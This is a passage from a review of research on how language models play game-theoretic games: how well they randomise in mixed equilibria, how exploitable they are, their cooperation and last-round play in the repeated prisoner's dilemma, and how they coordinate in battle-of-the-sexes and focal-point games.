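At k = 8, Top was the better reply to the average Column play of Haiku, Luna, Gemma and Nemotron, all of which chose Left more than 12.5% of the time. Bottom was the better reply to the average play of Qwen and of Gemini.

As Row, Gemini usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it expected Row to go for the large prize and therefore chose Right. Each choice is a best response to the belief behind it, but the two beliefs can't both be correct. In terms of the evolutionary models, premise 2 (agents best respond to their beliefs) holds, and play is not in equilibrium because premise 3 (beliefs are correct) fails.

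In a sample of 68 replies that Foster read, Gemma, Qwen and Haiku worked out an equilibrium mixture in all 48 of theirs, nearly always correctly, before arguing for a single action. As Column, Haiku chose Right because Right had the larger equilibrium probability, or Left because Left gave the two players more in total. Some of the resemblance to people may also come from memorised research, since Gemini named Goeree or Holt in its reasoning in 42% of its Row replies at k = 4 with a base prize of $100.

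### Carrying out a given mixture

In the second experiment, the model had to choose one letter with a probability stated in the prompt, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter otherwise. The experiment had no opponent or prizes.

When the two probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, they almost always chose the more likely letter. Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini always did, while Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. At κ = ½, *homo moralis* should cooperate with probability two thirds in the prisoner's dilemma, but a model that tried to follow this rule in the same way would cooperate almost every time.

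Language models generate text by random sampling, but once a model has chosen a letter in its reasoning, its final answer is almost certain to be that letter. Qwen's average error was 9 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18 when it reasoned first. Raising the temperature made immediate answers more varied, but pushed game choices towards 50%, whatever the equilibrium was.

Showing the models their earlier choices did not make them choose randomly either. Over ten decisions at a stated probability of 50%, five of the six models switched letters 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent who saw one choice could usually predict the next. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin does this in about a quarter of sequences.

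A random number generator largely solved the problem. Foster offered the models a tool that returned a number between 0 and 1, and in this task they used it almost every time. They typically chose the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, roughly what chance alone would produce.

### What an opponent can gain

The tool helped less in the game, because the models had to choose for themselves whether to randomise and with what probabilities. To measure how much an opponent could gain from their mistakes, Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best fixed action, then calculated its payoff against the other half. The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

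| | Used tool as Row, k = 8 | Top at k = 8, without → with tool | Opponent's gain, without → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 98% | 95% → 55% | 25.8% → −1.5% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 80% | 98% → 58% | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 38% | 99% → 78% | 15.9% → 6.6% |
| **Gemma 4** | 1% | 99.7% → 99% | 24.1% → 11.1% |
| **Qwen3.8** | 55% | 99% → 74% | 21.5% → 3.9% |
| **Nemotron 3.5** | 92% | 97% → 53% | 56.2% → 13.7% |

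With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at higher values of k, where the large prize favoured Top. Nemotron used it nearly every time but played the wrong mixture, choosing Left as Column 31% of the time at k = 8.

Without the tool, Nemotron was very easy to exploit because, as Column, it usually chose whichever action came first in the prompt. If that action was Left and k was 8, an opponent could earn about 7 times the base prize, compared with 1.875 times in equilibrium.

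Foster calculated these gains from recorded replies, assuming an opponent who knows the exact prompt, including the order of the actions. At k = 2, Row's choice depended almost entirely on that order, so an opponent who couldn't see it would gain little. At k = 8, the opponent would only need to know that Row nearly always plays Top. Foster did not test whether a live opponent would discover these patterns.

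### Averages that hide fixed answers

At k = 2, equilibrium requires Row to play Top half the time, and every model did so in 49% to 50% of replies. But these averages are misleading as evidence of randomising. Gemma chose the first action listed in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, and it averaged 50% only because Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts.

A better test is to give a model the same prompt twice and see how often its two answers match. If a player mixes evenly, its answers match 50% of the time. The six models' answers matched 94% to 100% of the time when they played as Row at k = 2.

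With the tool, Gemma's average distance from the equilibrium frequencies rose slightly, from 18.5 to 19.1 percentage points, yet the opponent's gain fell by more than half. The average distance doesn't reflect the change at k = 2, where real randomness replaced fixed answers and made Gemma much harder to exploit while its average stayed at 50%.

The same problem could affect Affonso's finding that 25 models approximate the equilibrium of matching pennies. His code shuffled the options every round, so a model that always picked the first one would have looked like a perfect randomiser. Grouping the choices by option order would show whether this happened.

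Averaging over rounds can also be misleading. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies. They told each copy in the prompt to maximise its own payoff and that the equilibrium was 50/50. At temperature 0, two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated between heads and tails in step, as did two copies of Qwen2.5-72B. Each player chose heads exactly half the time, as in equilibrium, but the matcher won every round.

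No model can randomise at temperature 0. But even at 0.7, the larger models reached roughly equal frequencies by alternating between actions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 12 games whose only equilibrium was mixed and gave the actions neutral names. None of the four models they tested came near the equilibrium frequencies. All four date from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer models.

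### Many agents with the same habits

Predictability does more harm when many people use the same model. In Foster's experiment, two separate requests with the same prompt produced the same Row action 90% to 99% of the time at k = 8. An opponent who has learned how one user's agent plays therefore knows a lot about how other users' agents play. If the agents mixed independently and correctly, experience with one would give the opponent no advantage against another.

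When copies of a model play against each other, their roles can determine which one earns more. At Gemini's average frequencies for k = 8, a copy playing Row would earn 1.01 times the base prize and a copy playing Column would earn 1.99 times. In equilibrium, Row would earn 1.875 times the base prize and Column 1.5 times.

The prompt can even coordinate the copies by accident. At k = 2, Nemotron chose the first action listed in nearly every reply in both roles. Foster's prompts listed Left first whenever they listed Top first, so two copies with corresponding prompts would almost always end up at Top and Left or at Bottom and Right. Row would earn 2 nearly every time and Column 1, although each would appear to mix evenly. (In games where both players want to match, the same habit would help them.)

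Shared habits also weaken a common defence of mixed equilibria, which is that individuals need not randomise if different members of a population make different fixed choices. In Ao and Wu's example, 70% of conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. This could happen without randomising if 70% of them always adopted it and the rest never did. Copies of one model given the same prompt are unlikely to split this way.

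### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

An ordinary quantal response equilibrium allows for errors but assumes that players randomise independently. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, drop this assumption by combining it with correlated equilibrium, where players follow a shared signal. Their model assigns a probability ρ(a, b) to each pair of actions. If the signal recommends action a to a player, that player's gain from switching to a′, weighted by how often the recommendation occurs, is

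Σ ρ(a, b) · [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)], summed over all the opponent's actions b.

In a correlated equilibrium, this gain is never positive. The new model allows the gain to reach some limit γ, which can differ between players and actions. Many distributions usually meet this condition, and the model selects the one that spreads probability most evenly. The result is a correlated equilibrium if every limit is zero, and all outcomes are equally likely if the limits are large enough.

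Zhao and colleagues compared the two models on twelve games in which each player has two actions and the only equilibrium is mixed. They measured misfit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a prediction matches the observed frequencies exactly. The correlated version had a lower average misfit for pairs of people (0.004 against 0.009) and a slightly lower one for pairs of OpenAI language models (0.235 against 0.243), but a higher one for pairs of one person and one language model (0.100 against 0.089).

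The comparison favours the correlated version because it has four adjustable limits in these games, while the ordinary version has one parameter. Both were also scored on the data used to fit them. With only one limit, the correlated version still fitted the human data better, at 0.007.

We can learn little about correlation from the language model data, because each model chose in a separate conversation and received no shared signal. The people and models in the mixed pairs never played each other either. Zhao and colleagues constructed these pairs by multiplying the frequencies of people's and models' choices, which makes the two sides independent by design.

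The new model also cannot describe the copies that alternated in step. In matching pennies, the most even distribution possible, with equal probability on all four outcomes, is already an equilibrium. The model therefore predicts that distribution whatever the limits are, but the alternating copies produced only two of the four outcomes. Explaining their play would require a model of the habits and prompts they share.

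## The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Being predictable hurts a player in matching pennies, but it can help in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a partner who foresees retaliation has a reason to cooperate. The repeated game is difficult because an agent has to plan, weighing what it gains now against what its partner will do later.

### The best response when play repeats

A payoff-maximiser should always defect in a known last round. Before that, the best response depends on the opponent's strategy and on the chance of another round. Defecting is best against an opponent that ignores the agent's moves. Against grim trigger, defecting gains 2 points immediately but loses 2 points in every later round.

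Suppose the game ends after each round with probability w, so that it lasts 1/w rounds on average. Against grim trigger, cooperating throughout earns 3/w points and defecting throughout earns 4 + 1/w:

| Stopping chance | Average length | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 100 rounds | 300 | 104 |
| **10%** | 10 rounds | 30 | 14 |
| **20%** | 5 rounds | 15 | 9 |
| **50%** | 2 rounds | 6 | 6 |

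Cooperating therefore earns more points than defecting if the game lasts more than two rounds on average. These totals are for an agent that cares only about its own points. A conditional cooperator that values mutual cooperation at 6 may cooperate even in a round it knows is the last, so cooperation that loses points can come from a preference for cooperation or from a mistake.

Whether defection is a best response depends on the opponent, as an early result shows. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in the other nine, and they describe it as unforgiving. But the program never retaliated, so defecting was the best response to it. GPT-4 earned 90 points, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned 72. When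 the prompt explained what the program would do, GPT-4 defected from the start, which earns the maximum of 95.

GPT-4 did worse against a program that always cooperated. It cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points. Cooperating in the first nine rounds was reasonable because GPT-4 could not rule out retaliation, but defecting in the tenth would have earned 2 more points at no risk. GPT-4 started to forgive defections when told in the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes.

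### A strategy for every situation

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model to choose in every situation that a player who remembers only the previous round can face. Recorded games show only what a model does in the situations that happen to arise. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, the options were L (cooperate) and R (defect), and the prompt said that the interaction would last "several rounds". Each model answered each question 50 times with a single letter. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

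| | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

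GPT-4o's answers amount to grim trigger. Claude's are a strategy known as Forgiver, which retaliates for one round and then cooperates again.

Because Pal and colleagues had each model's complete strategy, they could check whether it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it, meaning that the strategy is a best response to itself. All five strategies meet this condition in an infinitely long game, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's do when the stopping chance is 1%.

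The three failures are tiny. A player who always defects against Forgiver earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, for an average of 3, the same as cooperation earns. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, the defector comes out slightly ahead because the 5 comes first, with an expected total of 301 points instead of 300. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 randomly drawn opponents could earn more against Gemini's strategy than that strategy earns against itself.

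Claude's weakness also depended on how many past rounds the prompt described. When Pal and colleagues described the previous two, Claude punished a persistent defector for two rounds instead of one. Constant defection then earns only 7 points every three rounds, so cooperating with Claude becomes the best response.

### Shorter games and costlier cooperation

Pal and colleagues then stated the stopping chance in the prompt, using the four values in the first table. Claude's answers did not change. Llama switched to grim trigger when the prompt mentioned a stopping chance, but its answers stayed almost the same from 1% to 50%.

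Llama had no reason to adapt to the stopping chance, since grim trigger is an equilibrium at all four values (only just at 50%). Claude did have a reason, because a constant defector earns 3.01 points a round from Forgiver at a stopping chance of 1%, 3.22 at 20% and 3.67 at 50%, while cooperating earns 3 at every stopping chance. A payoff-maximiser paired with a copy of Claude should therefore defect, and it gains more by doing so in shorter games. A conditional cooperator who values mutual cooperation at 6 would keep cooperating at all four values, so a taste for cooperation can explain why Claude did not react.

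GPT-5 and Gemini did react to a higher stopping chance. GPT-5 became less willing to return to cooperation after a defection, and Gemini's first-round cooperation rate fell from 98% to either 20% or 46% (two tables in the supplement give different figures). Both changes were in the right direction, but neither model's strategy was an equilibrium at any of the four stopping chances.

In another experiment, each cooperator gave up x points to give its partner 10, and x ranged from 0 to 10. Claude played Forgiver at every value of x up to 9. Constant defection averages 5 + x points a round against Forgiver, so it earns more than cooperation when x exceeds 5. When x is 9, constant defection earns 14 points a round, compared with 10 for cooperation.

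At a cost of 10, mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still cooperated in every first-round reply, while Gemini cooperated in 14 of 50 and GPT-5 in 8 of 50. A strong dislike of ending up ahead of a cooperative partner could explain why three models always cooperated, but so could a habit of choosing L, which was always the cooperative option and always came first.

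A one-shot version of the standard game helps separate these explanations. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected in all 50 replies, so they do not choose L by default, and they can identify defection as the better choice when no rounds follow. Gemini cooperated 8 times. Llama cooperated all 50 times, which fits a preference for cooperation, a failure to identify defection as dominant, or a bias toward the letter L.

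### Adding one sentence to the prompt

The original prompt already told the models that their final reward was their total points. Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", which did not change the incentives. Claude then defected in all 250 replies. GPT-4o and Gemini defected in every situation except after mutual cooperation, where they still cooperated 30% and 24% of the time. Llama played grim trigger, and GPT-5 kept cooperating with partners who cooperated.

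Constant defection is a poor way to maximise points against a grim-trigger opponent. With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, it earns 104 points on average, while cooperation earns 300. Constant defection is the best response only if the agent is confident that its opponent ignores its moves. If the opponent either plays grim trigger or always defects, an agent that plays grim trigger instead of always defecting gains 196 points in the first case and loses 1 point in the second. Grim trigger therefore scores higher on average if the chance of a grim-trigger opponent exceeds about 0.5%. In a game that lasts five rounds on average, which is closer to "several rounds", the gain is 6 points and the chance has to exceed one in seven.

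If Claude had already been trying to maximise its own points and had cooperated by mistake, being told to maximise them should have made little difference. Its original cooperation must have had another source, whether a preference or a habit of reciprocating. But once Claude adopted the selfish goal, it pursued that goal badly. It gave the same answers when told to get more points than the other agent. Constant defection is a best response for that second goal, because a constant defector never ends up behind. Claude apparently treated earning as much as possible and earning more than its partner as the same goal.

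The mistake also lowered the models' scores against each other. Pal and colleagues calculated what the five strategies would earn in a tournament with a 1% stopping chance. Every model averaged between 2.9 and 3 points a round without the added sentence. With it, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini each averaged 1.36, GPT-5 averaged 1.54 and Llama averaged 1.79.

Cooperative instructions led to the opposite error. When told to "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit", Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in every situation, even after their partner had exploited them. The instruction does not require this, and against either model a constant defector would earn 5 points a round while the model earned 0.

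### Do the models understand the payoffs?

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a second game, the "harmony game", to check for misunderstanding. In this game, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, so selfish and altruistic players should both cooperate. Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner's move. No ordinary preference explains this, so it is good evidence of error. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time.

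In the main experiment, the models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners. The newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner, which always rewarded cooperation and often left defection unpunished. They cooperated in 18% of rounds with an extortionate partner, which cooperates just often enough that the other player earns more by cooperating, but keeps the larger share of the gain. In a long game, a payoff-maximiser should cooperate with the extortionate partner.

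The models may have refused because they disliked being behind. Their written explanations suggest another reason, that they expected retaliation to bring the partner back to cooperation. Retaliation might have worked on a real partner, but this one was a program that could not learn. If the explanations are accurate, which de Melo and colleagues caution they may not be, the models were acting sensibly on a false belief.

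### The last round

Pal and colleagues also had the five models play each other and themselves, with one game for each of the 15 pairings. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, all five models cooperated in every round. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games, while the other four models still cooperated in every round. By cooperating in the last round, each of these four gave up 2 points if its partner cooperated and 1 point if its partner defected.

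GPT-5's play is the best response to a partner who cooperates to the end but would retaliate against an earlier defection, but it is not a best response to another GPT-5. Two copies both defect in round ten and earn 28 points each. Either could have earned 30 by also defecting in round nine, because its partner was going to defect in round ten anyway.

Affonso found more variety in a larger dataset of 25 models and 38 games, in which the prompt also stated the number of rounds. His cooperation figures combine ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices by round.

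| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100 | 56 | 57 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 100 | 59 | 59 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100 | 61 | 32 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87 | 54 | 0 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 90 | 47 | 1.5 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 often cooperate to the end, the Gemini 3 models cooperate until the last round, when they defect, and a few models, such as GPT-5 Nano, defect from the start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls between the first two patterns.

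Opus 4.6 probably cooperated less in round ten (57%) than Claude Sonnet 4 did in Pal and colleagues' study (100%) because the two models faced different opponents. In Pal and colleagues' games, every partner had cooperated in all nine earlier rounds. Affonso's frontier models met programmed opponents, many of which defected. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, these rates would produce the 57% in round ten. De Melo and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round with a generous partner, whereas models generally defected against an extortionate one.

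Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the last round in Pal and colleagues' games, while Gemini 3 Pro never did in Affonso's. The newer model may plan better, but Affonso also let models write before choosing, while Pal and colleagues required a single-letter answer. Having room to write may matter, since GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, defected in the last round of all but one of its 68 games in Affonso's data.

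The Claude models' cooperation could reflect a preference for cooperating or a mistake. Affonso favours the first explanation because their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, but he grants that they may simply not apply backward induction. Claude Sonnet 4 always defected in the one-shot game, so it has no unconditional preference for cooperating. It could be a conditional cooperator, which defects against a stranger it does not trust and cooperates with a partner who has cooperated nine times. A model that copies its partner's last move out of habit could also behave in both ways. An experimenter could distinguish the two by announcing that the partner will defect in the last round, since a conditional cooperator would then defect and a copier would still cooperate.

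Whether Gemini 3 acts like a payoff-maximiser can depend on the prompt. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, the prompt described the partner's reputation, and the model saw a picture of the partner's face after every round. In the last round with a generous partner, Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner's reputation was good. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more often when the face had shown cooperative emotions than competitive ones. Neither signal should matter to a payoff-maximiser in the last round, but both could matter to a conditional cooperator who is unsure what the partner will do. Gemini 3 therefore looks like a conditional cooperator in this experiment and a payoff-maximiser in Affonso's, which is a problem for premise 1 (agents have stable preferences). GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round against the same generous partners.

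Small models can react to the length of a game without planning for its end. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters in repeated public goods games. The models cooperated more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed, but they did not stop contributing in an announced last round. A payoff-maximiser who plans ahead would also stop contributing in that round. Teo concludes that the models recognise the type of game and do not reason backwards from its end.

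### Differences between models and versions

Across Affonso's ten cooperation games, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's cooperation rate does not by itself show whether it played rationally. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but constant defection over ten rounds against tit-for-tat earns less than half as much as the best response.

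Part of the range comes from the design. The 16 mostly cheaper models played each other as well as programs, but the nine frontier models played only programs. Opus 4.6's opponent had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. If Haiku had kept its own rates of reciprocating but met the same mix of moves as Opus, its cooperation after the first round would have risen from 37% to 51%, closing nearly half the gap between them. (This overstates the effect of the design to some extent, because a model's own defections also provoke defections.)

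Llama 3.3 70B is the only model in both Affonso's experiments and those of Pal and colleagues, and it behaved very differently in the two. With fixed option letters and a temperature of 0, it nearly always cooperated with cooperative partners. With shuffled options and a temperature of 1, it cooperated 14% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22% after its opponent defected. Neither a stable preference for cooperation nor occasional mistakes can explain both results. The letters and their order may have influenced its choices more than the payoffs did.

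New versions of a model can also be much more or less cooperative than the ones they replace:

| Earlier version | Later version | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 Mini** | GPT-5 Mini | 38.5% → 6.3% |
| **GPT-5.3** | GPT-5.4 | 23.0% → 48.4% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% → 28.5% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5% → 56.8% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2% → 35.7% |

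Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but his own figures imply that it would defect 94% of the time instead of 50%. The 33 is GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate divided by GPT-5 Nano's, not GPT-5 Mini's.

Even so, these changes are large and happened within months. In the evolutionary models, preferences change more slowly than play, but a developer can replace a conditional cooperator with a near-constant defector in a single update. The newest language models in these experiments date from early 2026, so their successors may behave differently again.

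### Tournaments

The supplement to Pal and colleagues' paper summarises several earlier studies in which successful players reproduce. In one of these, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros entered two language model agents in each tournament alongside ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each participant's share of the next round of competition depended on its average payoff, and the researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each move. Most of the models were older or cheaper, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini. Claude forgave defections, OpenAI's models were relatively cooperative, and Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. Gemini's behaviour fits the selfish benchmark best, because exploiting an opponent who won't retaliate is a best response for a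 player maximising its own payoff.

Willis and colleagues (2025) came closer to the indirect evolutionary approach, because attitudes were what reproduced in their simulations. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, neutral or cooperative strategies, which the models then turned into code. Aggressive attitudes rarely took over. When the prompt used the language of game theory, they did better with GPT-4o than with Claude, because GPT-4o wrote more effective aggressive strategies. The success of a preference therefore depended partly on how well the model wrote strategies for it, which premise 2 (agents best respond to their beliefs) rules out.

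In Pal and colleagues' own tournaments, the five models' strategies played each other under 15 conditions, without the competitive or cooperative instructions. Claude won 12 of the 15 (11 if strategies did not play copies of themselves), usually with the strategy Forgiver.

That success depends on the other entrants, none of which always defected. With the original five strategies and a stopping chance of 1%, a constant defector would earn about 3 points a round from Claude and from GPT-5 but only 1.04 from GPT-4o's grim trigger. Its average over all five would be about 2.4, well below what the models earn with each other. But in a population of only Claude's Forgiver, it would earn 3.01 points a round, slightly more than the 3 that Forgivers earn together. A Forgiver earns only about 0.5 against a constant defector, and two constant defectors earn 1 each, so defectors would stay ahead as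 they spread. GPT-4o's grim trigger therefore helps protect Claude's more forgiving strategy in these tournaments.

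## Coordination games

In a coordination game, the best choice depends almost entirely on what the partner is about to do, whereas a payoff-maximiser in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma can ignore it. Coordination games test premise 3 (beliefs are correct) more than premise 2 (agents best respond to their beliefs), because two players who each best respond to mistaken beliefs can both lose.

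In the battle of the sexes, a player earns 10 points for meeting at its own favourite place and 7 for meeting at its partner's. If a player believes its partner will give in with probability q, insisting on its own favourite earns 10q on average and giving in earns 7(1 − q). Insisting is therefore the best response whenever q is above 7/17, or about 41%. Two players who each put q at one half will both insist and earn nothing. Premise 2 holds for both players, but Premise 3 fails because each believed the other had an even chance of giving in when both were going to insist.

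Kinder preferences would not help the players coordinate. Both ways of meeting are worth 17 points in total, so a player who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either. Two considerate players also miss each other if each goes to the other's favourite.

Over ten rounds, the possible outcomes differ greatly:

| | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| **Both take turns** | 85 | 85 |
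| **First insists, second gives in** | 100 | 70 |
| **First insists, second alternates** | 50 | 35 |
| **Both play the mixed equilibrium** | 41 | 41 |
| **Both insist** | 0 | 0 |

Being stubborn earns more points than taking turns only if the partner gives in after at most one missed round. A stubborn player earns 90 points with one miss and 80 with two.

### Predicting before acting

An early experiment by Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4, a model from 2023, with a program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite in all ten rounds, so it matched the program's choice in five. It earned 50 points, whereas alternating too would have earned it 85. GPT-4 behaved the same way when the options were relabelled or reordered and when the payoffs were changed.

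The researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move. It predicted the pattern correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was predicting as an outside observer. GPT-4 therefore failed to act on a belief that it could form, which is a failure of premise 2. Insisting on its preferred option might make sense early on as an attempt to make the program give in, but by round 10, when the program chose GPT-4's less preferred option, GPT-4 had nothing left to gain by insisting.

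The problem largely disappeared when GPT-4 was asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. It began to alternate from round 5, and the two players coordinated in eight rounds instead of five. Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. Those who faced the predicting version coordinated with it more often and scored higher.

A player that predicts its partner's choice earns less than the partner when the partner keeps choosing its own preferred option. Against an ordinary copy of GPT-4, the predicting version chose the partner's preferred option in nine or ten of the ten rounds, depending on which was player 1. It earned 7 points in each of those rounds, while the ordinary copy earned 10. This was still better than holding to its own preferred option, since two ordinary copies playing each other chose the same option in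 only six rounds.

### Meeting without a history

A program that alternates gives its partner a pattern to learn. A one-shot game has no history, so players have to rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, options that stand out to everybody. For example, people who must all name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100, although any number would work equally well if they all chose it.

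*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The probability that two randomly drawn players match is the sum of m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)) over all answers, where n is the number of players and m is the number who chose a given answer. When the instructions asked players to coordinate, a group of seven open-weight models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture.

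More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often wrote a long argument and then picked the first option, although the researchers had shuffled the list. Picking the first option works only if both players see the same order. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option worked much better, bringing them to the human level or above.

These questions involve no conflict of interest. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared games with and without such a conflict, using stories about AI risks, such as two organisations that need a common standard. Each of 15 models played once against a copy of itself without exchanging messages. The copies reached the best joint outcome in 80% of pure coordination games but chose the same option in only 47% of battle-of-the-sexes games, where two players tossing coins would match 50% of the time.

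Results for individual models ranged from 23% for GPT-5 Nano to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5. Random choice cannot produce a rate as low as 23%, so GPT-5 Nano's copies must have chosen different options quite reliably, as they would if each chose its own favourite. Different models playing each other did about 6 percentage points worse than copies of the same model, averaged over all the games in the benchmark.

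When a game is repeated, a pair can recover from a bad start. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) paired each of four models with a copy of itself for ten rounds with the 10 and 7 payoffs. All four coordinated better as the game went on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated well from the first round and almost perfectly by the last. GPT-4o reached moderate coordination, Mistral Large still failed to coordinate fairly often, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. These averages cover five languages and include agents that the prompt described as selfish, which coordinated much less. A model's low average may therefore reflect a stronger response to the word "selfish" rather than an inability to coordinate.

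### What a coordination index hides

Affonso reports much more uniform results. The 25 models he tested all scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on a coordination index, which he takes as evidence that models have converged on competent play. The index is the share of rounds in which the players' choices matched, averaged over six games: two versions of the battle of the sexes, two stag hunts, a focal-point game and matching pennies.

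Matching is not always a success in these games. In matching pennies, one player wants the choices to differ, and equilibrium play produces a match half the time. If the six games count equally, a model that coordinates perfectly in the other five and plays matching pennies correctly scores only 0.92 on the index. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt hare count as fully coordinated, although they earn 2 points each instead of 4. The index also doesn't record which player's preferred outcome a pair settles on.

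In the battle of the sexes, the frontier models faced only three programs. One always chose the first option, one always chose the second, and one alternated. Coordinating with these programs doesn't require the two players to form matching beliefs about each other. A model that always chose its preferred option would match them 100%, 0% and 50% of the time, an average of 50%, while a model that learned each program's pattern would soon match nearly every time. Separate results for the alternating program would show whether newer models still make GPT-4's mistake, but the index combines them with all the other results.

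### Copies that know they are copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prompted each model to maximise its own reward and told it that the other player was a copy of the same model. The copies played once, without exchanging messages, and each stated a probability for every action. The researchers scored the pair's expected joint payoff on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

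This makes zero a low standard. In the battle of the sexes, it corresponds to the mixed equilibrium, in which players fail to coordinate about half the time. Players can also score high without playing best responses. Two copies that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma score 1, even though each would earn more by defecting.

The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat this baseline in nearly all two-player games. Gemini reached the best outcome in five of the seven game types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types, including the stag hunt, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, including the battle of the sexes. With payoffs of 10 and 7, a score of 0.5 would mean matching about 74% of the time.

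The 11 open-weight models, which have at most 14 billion parameters, did well mainly in games where copies benefit from choosing the same action. In anti-coordination games, where players gain by choosing different actions, three of Google's Gemma models scored below −0.5. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes. With the payoffs above, that score would mean the players met only 6% of the time.

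Anti-coordination is difficult for copies because they are likely to reason alike and choose the same action. Suppose two copies see identical prompts and each chooses action A with probability p. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. GPT-5.6 Luna scored high in these games, so its copies must have used some difference between their prompts, most likely that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2. A rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action" solves the game if both copies follow it, and the same kind of rule would solve the battle of the sexes.

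Sinishaw and colleagues also put four to six copies of a model into two teams, and these larger groups did worse. With two actions, eight of the 11 open-weight models fell below the baseline in coordination games. With three actions, nearly every model fell below it in nearly every type of game. The commercial models did not play the team games because of the cost, so these results provide little evidence about frontier models.

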